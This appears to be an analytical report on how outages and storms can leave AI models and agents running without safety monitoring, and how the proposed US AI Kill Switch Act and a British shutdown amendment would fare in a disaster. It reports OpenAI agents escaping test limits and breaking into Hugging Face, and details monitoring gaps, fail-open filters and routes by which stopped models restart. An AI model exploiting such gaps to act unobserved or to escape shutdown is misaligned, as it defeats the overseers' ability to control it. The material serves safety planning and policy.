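The connection was down for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Barua reports that systems working entirely inside West US kept running, so in principle an AI agent there could have kept changing a database in the same region while nobody outside could see it or send it a command. There is no evidence that this happened.

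The outage also affected several of Microsoft's tools for monitoring and controlling systems. Barua lists Azure Monitor, the log service Log Analytics, the security monitoring service Microsoft Sentinel, and Azure Bastion, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. Barua also tracked related incidents at 19 other companies, 16 of which still had incidents open after Microsoft declared recovery. One of these, the cloud security company Wiz, warned that some customers might still see delays while it processed the backlog.

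A network failure can also make it hard for staff to tell which systems are still running. MongoDB, a database company, warned in *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026) that some servers might appear to be down and that changes to them might be delayed. If a failed connection made an AI company's dashboard show a model as stopped, staff might wrongly conclude that the danger was over. To confirm that the model had stopped, they would need evidence from the site itself, such as a drop in its electricity use.

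### Did the image checks block or let through?

OpenAI lists image-moderation requests, which check pictures for forbidden content, among the file-related features that returned errors or slowed down on 23 July. It does not say whether it blocked the pictures it couldn't check or let them through. It also does not say whether these were its own checks or requests from other companies that use its moderation service. If they came from other companies, those companies' software would have decided what to do with the pictures.

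The choice between failing open and failing closed matters because each harms different people. If users upload a million pictures an hour, one in 10,000 breaks the rules, and 5% of the checks fail, the company has 50,000 unchecked pictures an hour, about five of them forbidden. A system that fails open lets those five through, while one that fails closed returns an error message for about 49,995 harmless pictures. Many companies would probably accept five forbidden pictures among holiday photos, but they should not if the five might show child abuse.

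Some providers publish what happens when a check is unavailable. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure with a filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down, the service fails open, and "your request still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The answer carries an error marker, which Microsoft advises customers to check for. A customer can make its own program fail closed by discarding marked answers, but a customer that never looks for the marker won't know the filter was off. The policy covers Microsoft's service and doesn't show how OpenAI's image checks behaved in July.

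Anthropic made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checks the agent's proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August 2026, shortly before Claude's September outage.

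The two checks differ partly in what they guard. Someone still has to read or use an unfiltered answer before it can do harm, but an agent can delete a company's files in seconds. Failing closed is the better default for actions that nobody can undo, even though it interrupts work. Failing open is easier to defend for ordinary text if the company saves the unfiltered answers and checks them once the filter is back.

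A third kind of check, described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation if it finds a problem. OpenAI warns that an action may already be complete by then. It does not say what happens to an agent's work if the monitoring itself goes down.

### 3 September: Grok, Claude and ChatGPT

Six weeks later, three of the best-known AI services failed on the same morning. The times below are Pacific, from the companies' incident records and from press reports:

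| Service | First notice or failure | Recovered | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | Infrastructure issues |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis compute center |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once for 93 minutes, according to Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026). The worst period was probably shorter, because OpenAI had applied a fix by 8:50 a.m., as Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows. Users of Google's Gemini also complained of failures, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

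Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologized to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". In doing so, the company confirmed that the Memphis failure stopped Grok and affected others who use its computers. It did not name these partners or disclose the cause. Elon Musk promised corrective action but gave no further details.

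Anthropic may well have been one of those partners. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI campus in Memphis with 340 megawatts of power for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). It also shares Colossus 2, in the same city, with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. If Anthropic had all of Colossus 1 in September, Grok was probably running at Colossus 2, and the failure was either there or in something both campuses depend on.

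The timing also points to a link. Suppose Claude and Grok each have two serious incidents a month, at random times. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the chance that a given pair of incidents starts within five minutes of each other is 10 in 43,200. With four possible pairs a month, that would happen about once in 90 years. Real outages probably cluster in working hours, when engineers make changes, so such coincidences would happen more often than that.

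Still, Anthropic has not attributed its outage to Memphis. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notices, which name three models: Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Errors limited to certain models could mean that those models ran on the failed machines, but a software fault could produce the same pattern. It is also possible that the "compute partners" were Cursor and others.

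The evidence linking OpenAI's outage to Memphis is much weaker. OpenAI gave a different explanation, and its outage began more than an hour after the others. Assuming again two incidents a month, a ChatGPT incident would begin during a three-hour Claude incident about once every five years by chance. People who could not reach Claude or Grok may have turned to ChatGPT and added to its load, but OpenAI did not mention this.

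OpenAI said in its recovery notice that some people who control Codex remotely might need to pair their mobile device with it again, so restoring a service does not always restore a user's means of directing it.

Competitors that share a campus are exposed to the same weather. Epoch AI's satellite images show that Colossus 1 has relied entirely on cooling towers since February 2026. Removing 340 megawatts of heat by evaporation uses about 12,000 cubic meters of water a day, so a broken water main could stop Colossus 1 within hours unless it had large water tanks. Colossus 2 uses dry cooling, which works less well in a heat wave. A tornado or an ice storm could damage both data centers.

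This is a problem for anyone who uses one company's model to check another's. A bank might run its agents on Grok and have Claude review what they do, assuming that the two companies will not fail at the same time. If both models run in Memphis, the bank has less protection than it thinks. Ticong suggests testing a backup provider by temporarily removing the main model from a task. Such a test would reveal a missing password but not a shared location, so the bank would also have to ask both providers where their computers are.

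### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a company runs its monitoring at two sites, and each site is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of the time, which is one millionth, or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that 5% of each site's downtime comes from events that stop both. The shared part alone is 50 millionths. The other 95% can still coincide by chance, so the total is

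0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. A small amount of sharing has made the joint failure about 50 times as likely.

| Share of downtime that is common to both sites | Both down, per million | Both down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 11 | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 51 | 27 minutes |
| 20% | 201 | 1 hour 45 minutes |

A third site barely helps if the shared events stop all three. At 5%, the figure falls only from 51 to 50 in a million. The money for a third site in Memphis would do more good if it were spent on moving one of the first two to another state.

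The yearly averages also don't show how the unmonitored time is distributed. If each site has one nine-hour outage a year and one in 20 of them is shared, all monitoring will stop for nine hours about once every 20 years. Nine hours in a row is much more dangerous than 27 minutes spread over each year, because it gives an agent time to finish something harmful.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the shared part at AI companies. It should be high for two sites in the same city and, for weather, low for sites a thousand miles apart. But the DDoS protection that spread on 23 July shows that distant sites can fail together when they depend on the same provider. A company should estimate the risks from weather and shared software separately, because distance reduces only the weather risk.

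### What companies do when monitoring raises an alarm

OpenAI has published the most specific rule. It tightened its procedures after an incident in which its AI agents escaped their intended limits and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangement:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text.
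2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system has found concerning activity.
4. If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged.
5. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

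If both 30-minute periods run in full, a dangerous activity could continue for an hour after the system first detected it. The fifth step is still sensible, because it requires a pause when there is doubt, without proof that the model is misbehaving. The arrangement covers tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI extended it to all tool use for the stronger Astra models.

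Two cases, neither during a disaster, show that OpenAI can pause its own work when its staff and systems are available. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some uses of frontier models in its research clusters and decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had also suspended access to an internal model after limited use revealed new kinds of failure.

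Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. Its system can flag suspicious behavior, delay risky actions and alert staff, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, the system always detected eight and never detected 20. It caught the other 12 only in some trials, so running fewer checks during an emergency would probably reduce detection of attacks like these first.

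The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs. This could stop an agent even if the operator can't reach its data center, as long as the system that checks the credentials is still running somewhere and the agent needs them for its next step.

### What a regional disaster would take away

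OpenAI's rule works only if the monitoring model has computing power, the alert gets through, and a person responds. A storm could prevent any of these.

| What is lost | Closest evidence | What happens to the 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring model's computing | The May thunderstorm disrupted monitoring services in West US 2 | Nothing raises a flag, so the 30 minutes never begin |
| The alert channel | Microsoft's monitoring and log services had trouble on 23 July | The system raises a flag, but nobody receives it |
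| The responder | Hurricane Beryl left people in Houston without power or phone signal. No AI company has reported such a case | Nobody answers, and the activity continues unless software pauses it |

In the last two cases, the rule lets the activity continue when it should be paused. It calls for a pause when the responders are unsure, but a responder has to be available to make that judgment and carry out the pause. Axios reports that OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Until those exist, if nobody acknowledges a page within five minutes, it should go to a second team in another region, and software should pause the activity if that team doesn't answer either.

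Monitoring also needs more computing than a small emergency generator could power. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored model. If electricity use is proportional, a model drawing 100 megawatts needs about 20 megawatts for monitoring, and a one-megawatt backup could support monitoring for only five megawatts of model use. A company planning for disasters has to reserve enough power for monitoring or run less of the model.

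Companies will be tempted to cut monitoring during an outage so that they can answer more requests. Suppose a company has two regions, each with enough chips for 120 units of work. Each normally uses 75 units to answer requests and 15 to monitor them. If a flood stops one region, the other has 120 units to meet a demand of 150. If the company keeps monitoring at the usual 20% of the work spent on answers, it can answer 100 units of requests, or two thirds of the demand. Without monitoring, it can answer 120, or 80%. Many customers would welcome the extra 20 units, so the company should decide before a flood whether to keep monitoring.

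Reduced monitoring may still be possible if the link to the more powerful investigators breaks. OpenAI's first detectors inspect the model's internal activity, so they probably run on or near the same machines as the model. The model's servers could pause any activity these detectors flagged, without waiting for the investigators to review it. This would cause more false alarms, but the model would still be monitored.

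An outage can also disrupt alerts to customers. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring first sends a message containing only an identification number, and the customer's software then has to request the details from the API. During an outage like the one on 23 July, a customer might learn that something was wrong with an agent but not what it was. OpenAI also warns that an alert marked as paused does not confirm that the agent has stopped, so the customer still has to check its own records.

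The responders may also have lost some of their tools. An engineer who normally asks Codex to search the logs would have had to do it by hand on 23 July or 3 September. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Incident teams should practice searching logs by hand so they don't lose the skill.

### When the model stops too

The best objection is that a disaster that disables the monitoring usually stops the model too, since a flooded data center can't run either. On 23 July the image checks failed along with ChatGPT, and on 3 September Grok was unavailable to its users. No public evidence shows that any of the companies ran a model without its usual monitoring on either day.

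This is probably what happens in most outages, and it is a good reason not to treat every AI outage as a safety emergency. But that reason applies only when the model and its monitoring fail together, which is not always the case.

The clearest exception is a company that runs its model in more regions than it runs its monitoring. OpenAI's engineers moved traffic from the failed region to regions that still worked. If the monitoring for those requests had existed only in the failed region, the move would have left them unmonitored. OpenAI has since promised to expand failover for customer-facing and internal services, but it does not specify whether the internal services include monitoring.

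Partial failures are another exception. Suppose 10% of requests to a model fail and, independently, so do 10% of the safety checks. If the checks fail open, letting answers through when they fail, 9% (0.9 × 0.1) of all requests get an unchecked answer. The service would still mostly work for users, and staff busy with the errors might not notice the missing checks.

A network failure can leave an agent running unmonitored, as happened with ordinary systems in West US. Jobs that an agent has already scheduled on a customer's own computers also keep running.

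Monitoring can still have a gap after it restarts, because it may have a backlog to work through, as Wiz's did after the July outage. To avoid that gap, an AI company would have to wait until its monitoring had caught up before letting agents resume, which would leave its customers without them for longer.

### Stopping automatically without making things worse

These exceptions are a reason to use software that halts the model when its monitoring stops. An outage on 29 September shows why such software can put the service at risk. Customers using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Sweden Central region had intermittent failures for almost six hours. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that a routine software release cleared stored account information at a busy time. Traffic to the service that supplied this information rose to about 20 times its normal level and used up the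 available network connections.

Automated health checks then made the failure last much longer. Each copy of the service had to connect to a database to pass the check. The database was working, but the copies could not connect to it, so the software kept restarting them. Every restart left fewer copies to handle the traffic. Service began to recover at 15:40 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the outage began, when engineers changed the check so that it no longer needed a remote connection.

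A rule that stops a model whenever it loses contact with its monitoring could behave the same way. A network fault of a few seconds might halt copies everywhere, and thousands of customers would then retry at once. Engineers under pressure might remove the rule to restore service, as Microsoft's engineers reasonably did with their health check, which would remove the protection during the emergency it was meant for.

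A chip-level version would be harder to remove. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating license", Axios reports. If the licenses had to be renewed often, every chip that a storm cut off from the network would eventually stop working, without a responder. A hospital's AI system would also stop if it lost its connection, even if it was working properly, so the renewal period would have to be long enough to outlast ordinary network faults.

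A gradual response would be safer than an immediate halt. When a model's servers lose contact with the monitoring system, they could immediately block irreversible actions, because a short delay to a deletion or a payment seldom does much harm. They could refuse new agent tasks after five minutes and stop all agents after 30. Ordinary chat could continue with a local filter. In West US on 23 July, servers following this plan would have stopped the agents by 8:14 a.m., more than three hours before the network came back.

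## Shutdown powers: the US AI Kill Switch Act and the British data center amendment

Companies that can stop their AI models in an emergency have mostly built that ability by choice. In the summer of 2026, US and British lawmakers proposed requiring it and letting their governments order shutdowns. Neither proposal had become law by early December. The proposals don't mention weather, although a shutdown order given during a hurricane could fail at several points.

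### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites two incidents as reasons for the bill. In one, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. In the other, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, a method the sponsors consider awkward.

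The sponsor's 13 July draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate a covered AI system, offer it to others, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A company that used its models only internally would fall outside the bill, however powerful those models were.

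Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's office also lists throttling (slowing a model down) as a required ability, but under the draft the department would only have to consider requiring it. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After a hurricane, hospitals and relief agencies might rely on the model, so slowing it down could do less harm than stopping it.

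The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
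- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The first item doesn't specify who must interfere. A hurricane that blocks a company's stop command interferes with it in the ordinary sense, but a court would probably read the word alongside "sabotage" and require a deliberate act.

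The list also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which could rule out one of the sponsors' own examples, the Hugging Face break-in. The OpenAI model escaped from a test, so the company could argue that the break-in was part of that test. The government could reply that the draft's definition of red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) requires a "controlled environment", and that a model attacking another company has left it.

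A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its telemetry (the records of what the model did). It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile.

Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from AI makes $100 million a day, so the fine for violating an order would be at most a fifth of its AI revenue. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could go to court.

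The US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) does not appear to have advanced since its introduction, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### New Clause 12

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's cybersecurity rules and extends them to data centers. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed it as New Clause 12 (NC12), with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, as well as independents.

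Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow later regulations to give a shutdown power to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, but would not create the power itself. Under those regulations, the minister could direct the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems that a data center makes available to many people in Britain or to essential services.

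The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system has been compromised, that the use of an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that it poses a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks would include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

NC12 has more detailed rules on preparation than the American bill. The regulations would have to set requirements for data centers that train or run AI, covering:

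- the equipment needed to comply with a shutdown direction
- secure communication channels for the minister's use
- regular emergency exercises, to ensure that a site can receive a direction safely and carry it out
- a review before the site reopens, with incident reporting and measures to prevent a recurrence

Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offense. If the minister believed that someone was committing or about to commit that offense, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then ask the High Court to change or cancel the measures, or to order compensation.

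A direction to close a whole data center could also stop the monitoring of copies of an AI system in other countries. The minister would need to know what else was in the building, but NC12 doesn't require operators to keep a list of what their data centers host.

### What happened to the British proposal

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 alongside many other proposals, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel argued that having data centers in Britain allows the government to regulate them. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports three votes that day, including a 255–77 defeat for a proposed digital sovereignty strategy. NC12 did not become part of the bill, but by late August three members of the House of Lords had proposed a revised version of the amendment.

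NC12 placed duties only on data center operators. The revised clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale. This matters because an operator that rents out space may be able to stop one customer's model only by cutting the power. The revised clause also adds prison terms of up to two years. Lord Clement-Jones, one of its sponsors, called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

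Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. A week later the government had rejected the kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

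That argument is good for a model that runs abroad and attacks targets abroad, but weaker for one running in a London data center, because a British order would at least stop that copy. Cutting British hospitals off from a harmful AI agent would also protect them, even if the agent kept working in other countries.

On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models whose developers might delay their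 release there. Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown.

The bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Organizations can also prepare without a law. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to monitor any AI agents they use and to be able to "pull the plug" quickly. That advice is useful for a firm running a few agents, but the firm can stop only its own agents, not the developer's model.

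### A shutdown order during a hurricane

Suppose both proposals had become law, with the British one in its revised form. A company runs a covered model on the US Gulf Coast, in Ohio and in London. Its incident team and main control systems are on the Gulf Coast. A hurricane cuts off power and network connections there, and users' requests move to Ohio and London. Six hours later, the model's agents start disrupting payment systems in both countries. The damage passes $100 million, and both governments decide to order a shutdown.

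Officials first need evidence that the model is responsible. The clearest evidence would come from the company's monitoring systems, which may also be on the Gulf Coast. Officials would see payment systems failing, but they might not learn for hours whether a model was the cause, or which one. The British standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" would be easier to meet than the American one, which requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred.

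Under these texts, neither government could order the company to stop the model just because the storm had stopped the monitoring, if the model seemed to be behaving normally.

Once a government has decided to act, the order still has to pass through five links:

| Link | What the hurricane can break | American bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company receives the order | Phones and email at the main office | No delivery method | Secure channels for the minister |
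| Staff verify who sent it | Contact with the people who normally deal with the government | No provision | Covered if the channel proves the sender's identity |
| Staff and credentials are available | The incident team, its connections and the login service | Technical ability only, no staffing rule | Regular exercises could test both |
| The command reaches every copy | Control systems on the Gulf Coast | Covers all of the company's copies | Covers large-scale systems, but enforcement abroad would be difficult |
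| Someone confirms the result | Telemetry from the dark region | The company confirms, and the government checks | No confirmation required |

A chain like this is less reliable than any of its links. If each of five links works 90% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole chain works 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Raising one link's reliability to 99% brings the total to 65%. But in a hurricane, a single power cut could break several links at once.

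Criminals could also send a false shutdown order during a disaster, when the phones an engineer would use to check it with the government may not be working. Obeying the order would take the model away from every hospital that uses it. Business Quarter describes a similar problem with messages that tell customers about cyber incidents. In a survey for the email company Exclaimer, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

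Exclaimer, which sells email services, advises preparing for incidents by setting up trusted channels and an independent way to check messages. That advice also suits shutdown orders. The government could sign each order with a digital key, and staff in Ohio could verify the signature without calling anyone. They would need the government's public key on a machine outside the storm region.

The emergency exercises in NC12 would be the most useful measure in either text for the third link, but the clause doesn't specify how often to hold them or what they should assume. An exercise held on a calm day with the whole team present would miss most of these problems.

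The American bill would have the department publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and those could recommend such exercises. But the bill could also weaken the incentive to hold them, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the Ohio copies kept running because their stop command had to pass through a server on the Gulf Coast, the company could fix this after the storm and argue that it had broken no rule.

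Shutting down almost every copy of the model may not be enough. If it runs on 2,000 servers in Ohio and London, with 200 agents on each, a command that reaches 99.5% of the servers leaves 10 running, and their 2,000 agents keep working in the payment systems. An American order should also cover the London servers, because it applies to the company's model rather than to a building. A British order could stop the London copies but might have little effect in Ohio.

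The American bill is stronger on verification. It requires the department to confirm the shutdown through audits, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Inspectors could visit a site in Ohio the same day, but flooded roads could keep them from one on the Gulf Coast. If that site also sent no telemetry, the department could treat it as still running until other evidence showed that it had stopped.

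### Why a flooded site is not a shutdown

The hurricane has already stopped the model on the Gulf Coast, so part of the order may seem complete. But a flood destroys or disconnects computers, and the model can exist without any particular computer. Its weights are a set of files that a company keeps in several places. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, the files hold one terabyte. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, copying them takes

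8,000 gigabits ÷ 100 = 80 seconds

so a company that lost its last running copy could load the model somewhere else almost at once, if it had free chips. Failover is meant to do this without asking anyone, which is why the users in this example moved to Ohio and London before the staff had assessed the damage. A shutdown order has to override that software. Otherwise, as engineers stop the copies in Ohio, automatic failover could start new ones in another region.

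The Gulf Coast servers may also restart the model when power returns four days later, as they would after any outage. They were off when the government issued the order, so they never received the stop command. A restart would put the company in violation of the order without anyone having decided to violate it.

To avoid reloading a stopped model, each server could check a list of stopped models before loading any model, and refuse to load anything if it couldn't reach the list. This would delay recovery after ordinary outages, so the company would need copies of the list in several regions.

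The two proposals differ most in their rules for restarting. NC12 requires a review before a data center resumes work, and the Lords version extends this to AI companies. The American draft requires no such review. It preserves the weights, which investigators need, but doesn't specify what a company must fix or show before turning the model back on.

Neither proposal requires a review after a storm if no government has ordered a shutdown. A company could lose a data center region and its monitoring, recover both and restart the model without anyone outside the company checking what its agents did in the meantime. Grid disconnection in Texas has the same limitation, because it ends when the electricity shortage does.

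### The case that weather makes shutdown easier

Someone could reasonably object that bad weather only reduces what a government has to stop. If one of three equal regions is down, a third of the copies are already off. A model acting harmfully would have fewer chips to use, and the company would be short of capacity for new agents.

The coincidence should also be rare enough that lawmakers have more urgent problems to address. Suppose a company loses a region to weather for two days every five years and has one covered incident a year. Weather outages then affect it 0.11% of the time (0.4 days ÷ 365), so an incident would begin during one about once in 900 years.

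This objection is right about most storms and most companies. It is least convincing for a company whose control systems are in the region that fails. A shutdown becomes much harder if the company loses the only system that can send the command, whereas losing a third of the copies makes little difference, because one working command can stop a thousand servers as easily as two thousand.

The 900-year estimate also assumes the storm and the incident are unrelated. But someone could time an attack for a forecast hurricane, and an incident could grow unnoticed while the monitoring is down. Both possibilities are reasons to doubt the estimate, but nobody has measured either effect, so they don't provide a better one.

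Weather is therefore a weak reason to create a shutdown power, but a better reason to specify how one should work. Backup staff, verified orders and control systems in several regions would help during severe weather and also when a network fault cuts off a region, as happened on 23 July 2026.

### Would anyone have to report the gap?

Suppose the agents behave well, and the only problem is that the model ran unmonitored in Ohio and London for 21 hours. Resilience laws, which cover interruptions of important services, might require a report, and so might AI laws, which cover dangerous incidents involving models.

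The British bill belongs to the first kind. It requires an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. It doesn't limit incidents to attacks. In committee, a minister rejected a request to single out AI in the reporting rules because the bill is "technology-agnostic" and specifies no risk factors, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. A flood that shut down a London data center could therefore require a report.

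If monitoring fails on the Gulf Coast while the London data center works normally, the data center's operator has nothing to report and probably doesn't know what the servers were doing. The AI company may not have to report either, because it is unclear whether selling access to a model makes it a "relevant digital service provider". Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to find out whether the term includes generative AI.

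Another amendment, from Baroness Harding, would come closer to covering the gap by requiring regulated companies to report near misses and smaller incidents within 72 hours. A company would probably have to report a day without AI monitoring, if it was regulated at all. Other peers wanted narrower rules. Baroness Neville-Jones, for example, proposed removing incidents that only "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a data center incident.

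Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the EU rules for an AI agent depend on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers cloud and data center companies and requires them to prepare for all hazards, including floods and power failures. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or is capable of causing, severe disruption of the company's services or considerable damage to other people. A regulator could argue that 21 hours of unmonitored agents were "capable" of causing such damage, though the company could answer that its service never stopped and nobody was hurt.

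The AI laws depend more on harm or misbehavior. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither category covers a hurricane cutting a cable to the monitoring servers.

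The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

| Law | Report if a storm only stops monitoring? | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No | 15 days |
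| British bill (not yet law) | Probably not | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Arguable, if it covers the company | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after a month |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | No | Without undue delay |

Under these rules, regulators could receive reports about flooded buildings and harmful models but few about models that ran unmonitored with no known misbehavior. Reports of those cases would help show how often monitoring fails before a model misbehaves.

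A narrow rule could fill the gap by requiring a report whenever a frontier model runs for more than an hour without its usual monitoring, whatever the cause. The main drawback would be extra work for staff already dealing with a disaster, so the 72 hours for reporting could start when monitoring returns. Companies might also object that attackers could use the reports to learn when a model is unguarded. Regulators could keep the reports confidential, as the American bill would do with nonpublic information that companies submit.
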